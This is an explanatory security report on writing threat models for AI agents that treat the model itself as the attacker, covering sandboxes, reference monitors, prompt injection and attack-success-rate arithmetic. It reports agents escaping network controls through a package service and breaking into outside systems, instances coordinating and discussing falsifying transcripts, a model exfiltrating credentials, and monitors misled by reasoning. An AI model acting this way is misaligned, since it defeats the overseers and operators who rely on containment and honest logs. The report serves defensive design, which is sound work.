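# Writing threat models in which the deployed model is the adversary

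## What a threat model is, and what changes when the model is the attacker

A threat model is a written account of what a system protects, whom it protects it from, which of its parts the protection depends on, and what it does not try to cover. Engineers write one while they design a system and return to it when somebody reports a flaw and the team has to decide whether the flaw counts. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) say that a threat model serves to identify the threats that concern the designers and to rule other threats explicitly out of scope. Designers have to rule some threats out because a determined attacker with enough resources can break nearly any system.

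For most of the history of computing, the attacker in a threat model was a person or a program that a person had written. AI models now run commands, edit files and send messages, so some threat models name the AI model itself as the attacker. From here on, this report uses "model" alone to mean the AI model and "threat model" to mean the document.

### Four questions

An online shop, for example, protects its customers' card numbers and order records. The attacker is anyone on the internet who can send requests to the shop's server. The shop trusts its operating system, its database and its payment processor. Its threat model leaves out a burglar who steals the server, because physical security covers that, and may also leave out an employee who sells the customer list.

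Most of these answers have a technical name. A *trusted component* is a part that must behave correctly for the security argument to hold. Even a badly written database is a trusted component if a bug in it would expose the card numbers. The trusted components together form the *trusted computing base* (TCB), and if one fails, the guarantees that depend on it fail too. A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, such as the point where a stranger's request reaches the shop's server. A *non-goal* is an attacker, asset, configuration or property that the threat model does not cover.

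W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web's standards body, calls for a diagram of the system and its data flows, a list of threats, and a response to each. The list should include threats the authors cannot fix and threats introduced by third-party software. Authors may accept a threat if they write that down, so that a reader can tell the decision from an oversight. Shostack's *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) sets out a different set of four questions, which many engineers know: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether the analysis was any good. Those questions guide the threat modeling meeting, while the four about assets, attackers, trust and omissions cover what the resulting document should contain.

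### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model by itself only writes text. To complete a task, it needs a program that sends it a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions it specifies, sends back the results, and repeats until the task is finished. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses the common name for this program, the *harness*. The harness also stores the conversation and applies the permissions. An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps, using tools that a harness has connected it to, such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer).

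Builders usually confine an agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent can reach. Egress controls restrict where network traffic leaving the sandbox, called *egress*, can go. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the purpose of both is to cap the *blast radius*, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. For instance, a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it.

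*Prompt injection* is text, usually hidden in content a model reads, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve it. An *injected model* is one that is currently acting on such text. A *misaligned model* pursues a goal or uses a method that neither its developer nor its user intended, and it needs no outside attacker to do so.

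### The reference monitor

The central idea in the defence of agents dates back to at least 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, on which any of them could write and run programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the danger as a malicious user who already has legitimate access, so keeping outsiders out would not help. The study's remedy was the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the allowed operations, such as read or write, in the cells.

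Anderson set three requirements. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof. It must run on every access, which later writers call complete mediation. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, met none of them. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but it suspended that check for most of the operating system, including when the system was working on a user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken in more than once. *Kairos* (2026), a security design for agents, applies the same requirements, with the agent and its model in place of Anderson's malicious user.

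Many designers look for threats using STRIDE, a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) drew up for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. It covers spoofing of identity, tampering with data, repudiation (acting without leaving a trace), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that these categories overlap a lot, so the list is more useful for thinking of threats than for classifying them.

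### What an agent changes

Older designs put the attacker on the network, as in Rescorla and Korver's picture of the internet. The attacker controls the network almost completely and can read, alter or forge anything that crosses it, but the computers at either end are assumed to be sound. These designs also assume that a program does what its author wrote, an assumption so ordinary that few documents state it. The program may have bugs, and users may abuse it, but its author fixed its behaviour in advance. Insiders with full rights got less attention. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote that there was "very little we can do" about an administrator who turns rogue.

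The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and requests permissions to match, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no such program; it receives an instruction in English and composes its actions as it goes. Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for hosting code. For that request, the agent should be able to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but have no access to anything else in the user's account. Nobody could have listed these permissions before the user typed the request.

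The agent also starts with valid credentials. An ordinary intruder has to steal a password or find a vulnerability, whereas a coding agent typically inherits its operator's files, passwords and network access when it is installed. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) contrasts this with Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 rule that the default should be no access. Anderson's scheme needs amending because his monitor checks what the user is allowed to do, and an agent works for a user who is allowed to do nearly everything. Checking the user's identity would therefore not stop a hijacked agent.

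Anthropic ran into this in February 2026 during a red-teaming exercise (an authorised attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses). A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that, among routine setup steps, asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee was allowed to read the credentials file and had typed the request personally.

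An agent can also be attacked through the text it reads, which is called prompt injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack that uses a web form to slip commands into a database, because a database can keep commands apart from data. A language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. In a post, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix because the model has no internal line between instruction and data, and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf.

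### Taking the model out of the trusted computing base

Trusted components need to behave predictably under attack, and a model does not. Christodorescu and colleagues found that many agent systems put the model at the centre of the trusted computing base (TCB). They consider this a weakness because attackers will look for the 1 percent of cases in which a 99 percent reliable check fails to refuse a forbidden action, and no one can prove that a model will always enforce a rule. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, a strong model, fit this account. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, it was about 0.1 percent for a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted along the way. A defence this strong is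 well worth having, but it cannot guarantee that an attack will fail.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by several of the same researchers, therefore puts the model outside the trusted computing base (TCB). The TCB consists of the host operating system, the sandbox, the security policy and the reference monitor, and the security argument has to hold for any model, whether prompt-injected, misaligned or wrong. Joshi similarly describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the TCB, so every interface the model can reach has to withstand hostile use, just as an operating system has to withstand hostile programs.

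*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) provides some evidence that treating the model as the attacker helps. The paper's system, CapScope, decides what a task may access before the agent opens any files, using only the developer's request and the file names. It then gives each agent working on the task only the permissions for its own part, and checks every tool call against them. The researchers planted malicious instructions in bug-fixing tasks and ran each arrangement 75 times. The planted action took effect in 3 runs under CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 under more usual arrangements. The agents completed 68 repairs under CapScope and 68 to 72 under the others. CapScope blocks the tool calls that result from an injection, but doesn't make the model harder to fool. The test covered only five Python tasks, and an injected agent can still misuse any permission its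 task needs.

Not everyone includes the same components in the TCB. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, describes the model as an "untrusted code generator" but includes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, in the TCB. This makes some sense, because anyone who tampered with the weights would control what the model does. But a threat model that trusts the weights can't defend against a misaligned model, because the misalignment is in the weights.

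A harder objection is that a capable enough model will break out of whatever confines it. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs got around their network restrictions through a shared package service and went on to compromise systems at the AI company Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete mediation, because the sandbox blocked direct connections but not the outside requests that the package service would make on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis seems right, but finding all such services in advance is still hard. The risk of escape is a reason to distrust weak containment, but hardly a reason to go back to trusting the model.

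### A running example: the bug-fixing agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs in a private repository, the store that holds its source code and the history of every change. The company is invented, but the arrangement is common. The harness runs on a company server and the model at an outside provider. The agent can use:

- a shell inside a sandbox, which holds a working copy of the code;
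- a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of public software libraries and is the only network address the sandbox can reach;
- web search, which the harness performs on the model's behalf;
- a repository token, a password-like string that allows its holder to read the code and upload a new branch (a proposed version, separate from the main code). The harness keeps the token outside the sandbox and uses it when the model asks.

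A run begins when a developer assigns a bug report. The harness fetches the code into the sandbox and sends the model the developer's request, the report and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, such as one to run the tests. The harness checks the call against its permissions, runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output. This repeats, perhaps dozens of times, with calls to read files, look up an error message, install a library and edit the code. The final call is to upload a branch. A build server compiles and tests the branch automatically, and a developer reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the main code.

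The trust boundaries lie along that route.

| Crossing | What passes | Why it is a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report to harness | The report, with any customer emails or error logs pasted into it | Outsiders may have written part of the text |
| Model to harness | Requests to use tools | The model is outside the TCB |
| Sandbox to harness | File contents and command output | Libraries and test programs can print anything, including instructions |
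| Sandbox to package mirror | Library names go out, library code comes back | A mirror that fetches missing libraries on demand is an indirect route to the internet |
| Harness to search service | Queries go out, strangers' web pages come back | A query can carry source code, and a page can carry an injection |
| Harness to repository | The new branch, under the company's token | The repository sees a valid token, whoever composed the change |
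| Branch to build server | Code that the model wrote | The build server runs it before any developer has read it |

The last row is easy to miss. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists the agent itself among the threat actors. It treats automated build systems as a separate zone because they often hold an organisation's secrets and can deploy its software. Code that was harmless in the sandbox may have access to much more in a build system.

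Some of the company's source code also goes to the model provider with every message. Although this flow crosses no boundary in the sense above, the threat model should include it and record that the company accepted it when it chose a hosted model.

The company wants its source code to stay private, apart from what the provider receives. The main code should contain only changes that a developer has approved. Nobody should be able to use the token for anything except this agent's work, and the agent should not be able to reach the company's other machines, including the build server.

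## Deciding which attacker to describe: mistaken, injected, misaligned or coordinated

The company has listed what it wants to protect and now has to decide which attacker to protect it from. Suppose its bug-fixing agent pastes a page of private source code into a web search. The model may have made a mistake, pasting in extra text to find the error message faster. A customer's email in the bug report may have contained hidden instructions to paste the code. The model may have been pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or carrying out its part of a plan shared by several instances. The damage is the same in all four cases, but the next attempt and the fix will differ depending on the cause.

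Government documents tend to sort these threats by cause. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes hostile data that reaches a model in training or in use, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries co-wrote, has separate headings for misaligned goals, deception and malicious exploitation.

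A defender also needs to know how each attacker will behave. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a threat by the attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. When the attacker is a model, its knowledge is the information about the defences that it picked up in training, has in its context or can reach with its tools. It is also worth describing whether the model attacks the defences themselves and which signs would reveal that it is an attacker.

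### Four profiles

A *mistaken model* is trying to do what the user asked, but it misreads the request, or makes a small error early on and builds on it for dozens of steps. It may know a lot about the defences, but it doesn't use that knowledge to get round them, and it damages them only by accident, for instance by deleting a settings file during a clean-up. The error usually ends with the session, but agents with a memory can act on a false premise long after its source has gone, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Because the model hides nothing, its mistakes appear in the logs as failed commands, broken tests and strange choices.

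An *injected model* pursues the goal of the outsider who wrote the text it is following, often to steal data or passwords. The outsider may have studied the product's documentation or practised on a copy, and the model can explore its environment once it is running. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the outsider gains "a sophisticated actor already positioned inside the target environment". The injection normally ends with the session, but Anthropic warns that one saved in a memory file or a shared folder loads again every time the agent starts. The model will attack the defences if the injected text tells it to. The best sign of injection is that the model changes what it is doing just after reading something from outside. Defenders have to catch it early, because once the data has been sent out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

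A *misaligned model* can be mundane. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a reboot. Anthropic assessed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models pursued the assigned exercise recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. Each worked alone, none tried to hide what it had done, and none showed a goal beyond the exercise.

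Many researchers worry more about a model that behaves well under test and pursues a hidden goal after deployment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* calls this the "agentic insider threat" and concludes that no test before deployment can detect it. That is true by definition, because the term covers only models that pass the tests. Real misaligned models may be easier to catch. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the recklessness of Claude Mythos 5, but once staff knew what to look for, they built a test in which the model misbehaved most of the time. A threat model should therefore state whether it covers a reckless model, one that hides its goal, or both.

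The survey also enters "N/A" for a misaligned model's knowledge, which is doubtful because a model with a shell can read any settings the sandbox exposes and may have been trained on the harness's source code. Its misaligned tendency is in its weights, so it returns in every new session even without memory. The model will attack a defence that stands between it and its goal. Signs include repeated probing after a refusal and written reasoning about why a restriction doesn't apply. That reasoning can also mislead monitors. When Anthropic ran new monitors over the incident transcripts, the ones that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation.

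*Coordinated instances* may be injected or misaligned. An attacker who compromises one agent can spread the compromise to others, particularly where the harness treats another agent's report as more trustworthy than a web page. Misaligned instances can also find each other without help. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Such a group pools its knowledge, and its notes in shared storage outlast any single run. It is also better placed to attack the defences, since one instance can test a control and get caught while the rest learn from the result. The signs are spread across runs, so any one log may look unremarkable. They include files that no task called for and the same unusual technique appearing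 in unrelated tasks.

### The user as attacker

Anthropic divides the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. For example, a user may want the agent to skip an annoying check, or may run a destructive command without understanding it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a malicious employee who asks an update agent to install a security patch on every device and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, although the employee's would not.

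Such users exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and surveillance. Most of that activity is the model provider's problem, and both NIST and the Frontier Model Forum exclude the use of agents to mount cyberattacks from their writing on agent security. A company that deploys an agent still has to consider misuse by its own staff. In that case the model is doing what a legitimate user told it to, so its behaviour may look normal, and the defender has to examine the request and the person who made it.

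Injected instructions can be hard to distinguish from a user's own. In an Anthropic exercise, an employee pasted in a stranger's prompt, so the user gave the model instructions that served the stranger's goal.

### One policy for every cause

Some researchers think a defender can treat all these attackers alike. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". An agent affects files, networks and other systems only through its actions, and the reference monitor checks each action and its context against the policy. The defender therefore doesn't need to know whether the model made a mistake, followed an injection or had a backdoor in its weights.

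Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor on this principle. Their system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results, along with which earlier events may have influenced each one. In their example, a user wants an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads a confidential file and tries to send the email, and a single rule stops it:

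- deny a message if it goes to an outside recipient, depends on untrusted input and depends on sensitive data.

Dependence passes through intermediate steps. If the agent copies the confidential text into a note and then writes the email from the note, the email still counts as sensitive. The researchers say that they "need not model *why*" the agent tried to send it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes prompt-injection attacks, FORGE was about as secure as an existing method that tracks the flow of information, but it let agents complete substantially more of their tasks.

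The cause still matters when somebody writes the rules. Suppose a misaligned model reads the confidential file and emails it to an outsider without having read anything untrusted. The rule does not apply, because it requires all three conditions. The company could drop the condition about untrusted input, but then the agent could never send confidential material outside, even to a client who is entitled to it. FORGE would enforce either version equally well, but whoever wrote the original rule was thinking of an injected model.

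The evidence for the cause-independent approach also comes mostly from injection. All eleven attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses in detail involve an outside attacker, and it discusses misaligned agents mainly through the OpenAI incident. The logic extends to other causes if the policy is right and the monitor works. *AI Security Priorities* similarly argues that most work on agents under a human attacker's control would also help against a model that attacks on its own.

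### What a single profile leaves out

The policy has to allow some harmful actions. The bug-fixing agent has permission to upload a branch, and the monitor can't tell a branch with a subtle security hole from any other. A mistaken model leaves holes more or less at random, so the tests and the reviewer will find many of them, but an attacker would choose a hole that they are likely to miss. A company that plans only for mistakes will therefore overestimate how much its code review protects it.

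A single profile also tends to describe a single run. FORGE can record several agents, but only the exchanges it observes, and OpenAI's agents communicated through a package service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reasonably classes this as a failure to control the flow of information. But a designer is unlikely to look for storage that two runs can both write to without first imagining that the runs might cooperate.

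The attacker's patience also matters, because a patient attacker can spread an attack over many steps or runs. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can split a forbidden act into steps that each look harmless, which defeats a monitor that judges each step separately. Similarly, a limit of ten web searches per run does little against an attacker with a thousand runs. Fixes may not last either. OpenAI reports that after it tightened the package service, agents found a new way to pass notes through it. The agents' model was trained while an earlier message board was in use.

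Attacks on the trusted computing base (TCB) are the easiest to leave out of a threat model. A mistaken model will rarely test the harness for weaknesses, and someone who plants an injection usually wants data. A capable misaligned model may attack the monitor itself, and it has time to do so, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Palumbo and colleagues allow for an agent that attempts arbitrary actions, but they exclude policies that would authorise it to tamper with the monitor. A team that followed only their threat model could easily leave the monitor's defences untested.

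The cause also determines what to do after an alarm. If the model was following an injection, the team can find the injected text, remove it from any memory files and keep using the same model. If the model is misaligned, every instance has the same fault and cleaning up files won't fix it. In June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to a security evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. About two weeks later, agents from the same kind of evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

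It makes sense, then, to write one policy for all causes and to keep the separate profiles for testing, monitoring and response.

### How far the comparison with human insiders goes

Organisations already defend themselves against people who have legitimate access and misuse it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that governments should extend those defences to AI models. Under official US definitions, insider risk arises when an insider with authorised access takes actions that can damage national security, knowingly or not. Models now have such access, including on classified military networks. In research settings they have sabotaged work, attempted blackmail and lied about what they had done, although the memo cautions that they won't necessarily do so in deployment. It concludes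 that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

The part about access holds up well, and the familiar remedies of narrow permissions, activity logs and quick withdrawal of access apply. The definition does not require intent, so it also covers a model that errs. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, goes further and describes a "synthetic insider threat" that is entirely invisible to conventional detection. That seems too strong, given that a fairly ordinary network alarm did go off at OpenAI and people saw it but misjudged it.

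The comparison is weaker on motive. Security vetting asks about debts, foreign contacts and drinking because these can make a person easier to bribe or blackmail. A model has none of these, and the nearest substitute is its written reasoning, which is sometimes frank. Wijk and colleagues found agents openly discussing how to falsify their transcripts. But as the Mythos 5 case showed, a monitor can read the reasoning and still reach the wrong conclusion.

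Shutting down a run stops that run, but there is little reason to expect the threat of shutdown to deter the next one. An employee who thinks of stealing files could lose their job, their reputation and possibly their liberty. By contrast, some of the agents in the OpenAI incident volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the other agents.

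A fault in a model's weights is present in every instance, whereas one employee's disloyalty is little evidence that a colleague is disloyal. Requiring two approvals for a sensitive action therefore gives less protection if both come from the same model. But defenders can also test a model in a way that employers can't test a person. Anthropic's investigators could restart a model from a chosen point in an incident, change the evidence it saw and check whether it acted differently.

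*AI Security Priorities* says that an internal AI system combines "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats, since an agent has an employee's access and can take a stranger's orders. This is more accurate than the comparison with human insiders in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. The survey calls that analogy precise because, it argues, the most dangerous human insiders have absorbed a subtly wrong version of their organisation's goals. That is doubtful even for humans. Robert Hanssen, the FBI official whom Pistillo and colleagues cite, sold secrets to Moscow for money.

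The Apollo memo's recommendations are sounder than its slogan. It recommends that agencies test models under hostile conditions in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously, and add controls that prevent harm even when a model evades both the tests and the monitoring. These measures don't depend on inferring a motive or threatening punishment.

### Whether to assume the worst

Wu and colleagues describe about the most capable attacker possible, a "superhuman adversary" that they assume knows every available action, every rule and the logic that checks them. They argue that models will outgrow human oversight, so a defence that depends on the model's limitations won't last. Their system requires the agent to express each action in formal logic, and a solver then checks it against fixed rules.

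But the same threat model assumes that the adversary can't bypass the monitor, alter the solver or rewrite the rules. The paper describes its stance as pessimism about the model and optimism about the isolated checker. A superhuman adversary would presumably attack the checker first, and OpenAI's agents escaped by attacking part of their own containment. The assumption is useful for studying how a set of rules holds up against an ingenious opponent, but it isn't a worst case for the whole system.

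*GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a coordinated AI attacker for Google DeepMind's internal agents, and treats the company's employees and weaker models as trusted.

People usually object that such assumptions rule out useful work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice excludes the bug-fixing agent, because the source code is private. Palumbo and colleagues complain that sandboxes often block legitimate work along with attacks, for example by forbidding all external email. Anthropic argues that organisations lose more by not deploying agents as the agents become able to do the work of a person or a team. It held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it considered the potential damage too great, so pessimistic assumptions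 do sometimes prevent a deployment entirely.

Limits on an agent often interfere little with its work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user for permission before each command or edit. The company then added a sandbox that lets the agent write freely in its own workspace and blocks the network by default. Permission prompts fell by 84 percent because the limits no longer depended on the agent's good behaviour. Anthropic had a harder time with Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside it.

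Optimism about the threat also has drawbacks. OpenAI says that its research controls balanced security and utility based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It had not allowed for agents that would cooperate and attack the package service.

The objection is strongest where no fixed limit can contain the damage. Keeping the repository token outside the sandbox stops any of these attackers from copying it, and the agent loses nothing. Web search is harder to secure, because the only complete protection against leaks through queries is to turn search off. A company that keeps it on should assume that a hostile model could leak code through it, reduce how much could leak as far as it can, and record the remaining risk as accepted.

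### The attackers of the bug-fixing agent

The invented company runs several bug fixes at once, and the runs share the package mirror and the repository, so coordination needs its own row. The developer who assigns the work also needs one.

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge of the defences | What outlasts the run | Attacks on the defences | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken model | To fix the bug, by a wrong or careless route | Tool descriptions and error messages, which it does not use for evasion | Faulty code in a branch | Only by accident, such as a bad edit to a build file | Open errors, failing tests, a new approach after a refusal |
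| Injected model | Whatever the author of the text wants, such as private code or a hidden flaw in the branch | What an outsider can learn about the harness, plus anything the model can read during the run | Instructions saved in the code, where later runs will read them | If the text calls for it, for example through code that runs on the build server | Actions unrelated to the bug, soon after the model reads a report, web page or library |
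| Misaligned model | To make the tests pass by means nobody approved, or a concealed goal | Everything in the sandbox, plus whatever it learned in training | The tendency itself, which is in the weights | Yes, where the harness, mirror or build server stands in its way | Weakened tests, repeated probing after a refusal, reasoning that dismisses a limit |
| Coordinated instances | A shared goal, even at the expense of one run's bug fix | The combined findings of all the runs | Notes in branches or on the package mirror | Yes, with one run testing a control for the others | The same odd technique in unrelated runs, unexplained branches or package requests |
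| Misusing developer | To get at code or systems beyond the developer's own rights, or to avoid a check | Internal documentation and familiarity with the review process | The developer's account and any standing instructions to the agent | Possibly, by asking the agent to change build settings | Requests that match no open bug, or one person both assigning and approving a change |

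## Setting the attacker's capabilities from test results

The company's table still lacks a column for how capable each attacker is. A useful entry would take the form "the attacker can do X with probability p in k tries" and list the test conditions behind p: the model, the attacker, the safeguards in force and the date. "A sophisticated attacker" is too vague, because two engineers could read it in opposite ways when a bug report arrives. For an agent, the probabilities come from tests of how often injected text takes control of a model, and from tests of what a model can break into when it tries.

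### Attempts and scenarios

Testers can measure an attack success rate per attempt or per scenario. Gray Swan ran a public challenge with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and participants broke one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 1,613 of 110,089 chats. Gray Swan reports this as 1.47 percent, which is a rate per attempt. A rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts works. Each scenario consists of an ordinary task, such as sorting an inbox, a place where the attacker can put text, and a harmful action that counts as a win.

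An attacker's measured success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that attackers on Gray Swan's platform beat all 50 of the agents they faced, although only one chat in 25 produced a violation. The success rate is therefore 100 percent when counted by agent and 4 percent when counted by chat.

An attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan competition with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. After removing duplicates, it counts 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions for judging and 8,648 successes. The paper divides successes by attempts, which gives a rate of 3.2 percent; dividing by submissions would give 12.8 percent. In most scenarios the attack also had to stay hidden, so the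 attacker got no credit if an agent leaked a password and then mentioned the leak in its final reply. For a team worried about any leak, hidden or not, these rates are therefore somewhat low.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks. It takes few resources to run and makes models easy to compare, but it goes out of date. Dziemian and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks still include attacks written for old models, and that newer attacks have beaten defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

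An adaptive attacker adjusts each attempt based on how the model responded to the last one. The attacker may be a person or a program such as Shade, Gray Swan's automated red-teaming tool. Threat models should use adaptive results where they exist, because a real outsider can practise on a copy of the product before sending anything to the target. What the outsider learns also carries over to other scenarios and models. In the competition, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, and Zou puts the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15 to 50 percent. One hostile email may therefore be the best of a thousand drafts, and a benchmark's success rate for first attempts would understate its chance of working.

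### The arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, roughly 0.1 percent for one attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive ones, come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. If every attempt had the same chance p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k = 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5 percent.

The measured figure is lower, possibly because the single-attempt rate was rounded. A true rate of 0.05 percent would give 4.9 percent after 100 attempts, and 0.15 percent would give 13.9 percent.

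Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Suppose the attacker succeeds in one attempt in 70 in 7 percent of scenarios and never succeeds in the rest. The average is still 0.1 percent per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has won in only 5.3 percent of scenarios, because most of the extra attempts went into scenarios where it could never succeed. Uneven difficulty always lowers the result below the figure for independent attempts with equal chances of success. An attacker who learns from failures raises it again, and the net effect depends on the benchmark.

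Figures for an older model suggest that difficulty is uneven. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two rates would be 38 percent and 99 percent. The formula's estimate is therefore acceptable for ten attempts but far too high for 100.

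Neither 9.5 percent nor 5 to 6 percent is an upper bound on the risk. The 9.5 percent figure assumes the benchmark's attacker, and a better attacker would start from a higher p. The 5 to 6 percent figure covers only 100 attempts and the benchmark's scenarios. *Gray Swan*, by hugobowne, counts 19 scenarios in Anthropic's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview. If attacks always succeeded in just one of those 19, that scenario alone would produce a rate of 5.3 percent.

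### Ten thousand hostile inputs

At a success rate of 0.1 percent, 10,000 hostile inputs produce an expected 10 successes. This calculation holds even if the attempts are not independent. It also fits the competition data, where successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas. Success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would mean 50 to 850 successes from 10,000 inputs.

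The spread around the average depends on where the inputs come from. With 10,000 unrelated attacks, the chance of no successes is about 1 in 22,000. With 10,000 copies of one email, the result could be close to all or nothing, most likely no successes but with a small chance of thousands. A company that faces one determined group is closer to the second situation, so an average of 10 would mislead it about a typical year.

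### Rates for later models

Published rates vary with the setting at least as much as with the model.

| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 0% | 0% across 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, adaptive attacker | About 0.1% | 5–6% in 100 |
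| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding environment, adaptive Shade attacker | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | – |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat. The newest model in the table has a rate 70 times that of its predecessor, but this is no evidence that it is weaker, because the test and the attacker both changed. The 0.1 percent figure is the wrong one to use in a threat model for a coding agent.

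For newer models, Anthropic's summaries give rankings. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 Anthropic's most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection (injection through content the agent reads). A ranking doesn't give a value for p, so a team that uses one of these models needs to get the rate, the number of attempts and the attacker from the detailed results.

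According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has continued the competition with rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. The report also describes a three-week bounty for indirect prompt injections against production agent harnesses. The bounty's results should be closer to what a company faces than tests of a model alone, because the harness can stop an attack that works on the model.

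### What the model can break into

An injection rate measures only the first step of an attack. The capability column also needs to record how skilled the model is once it is working against the company.

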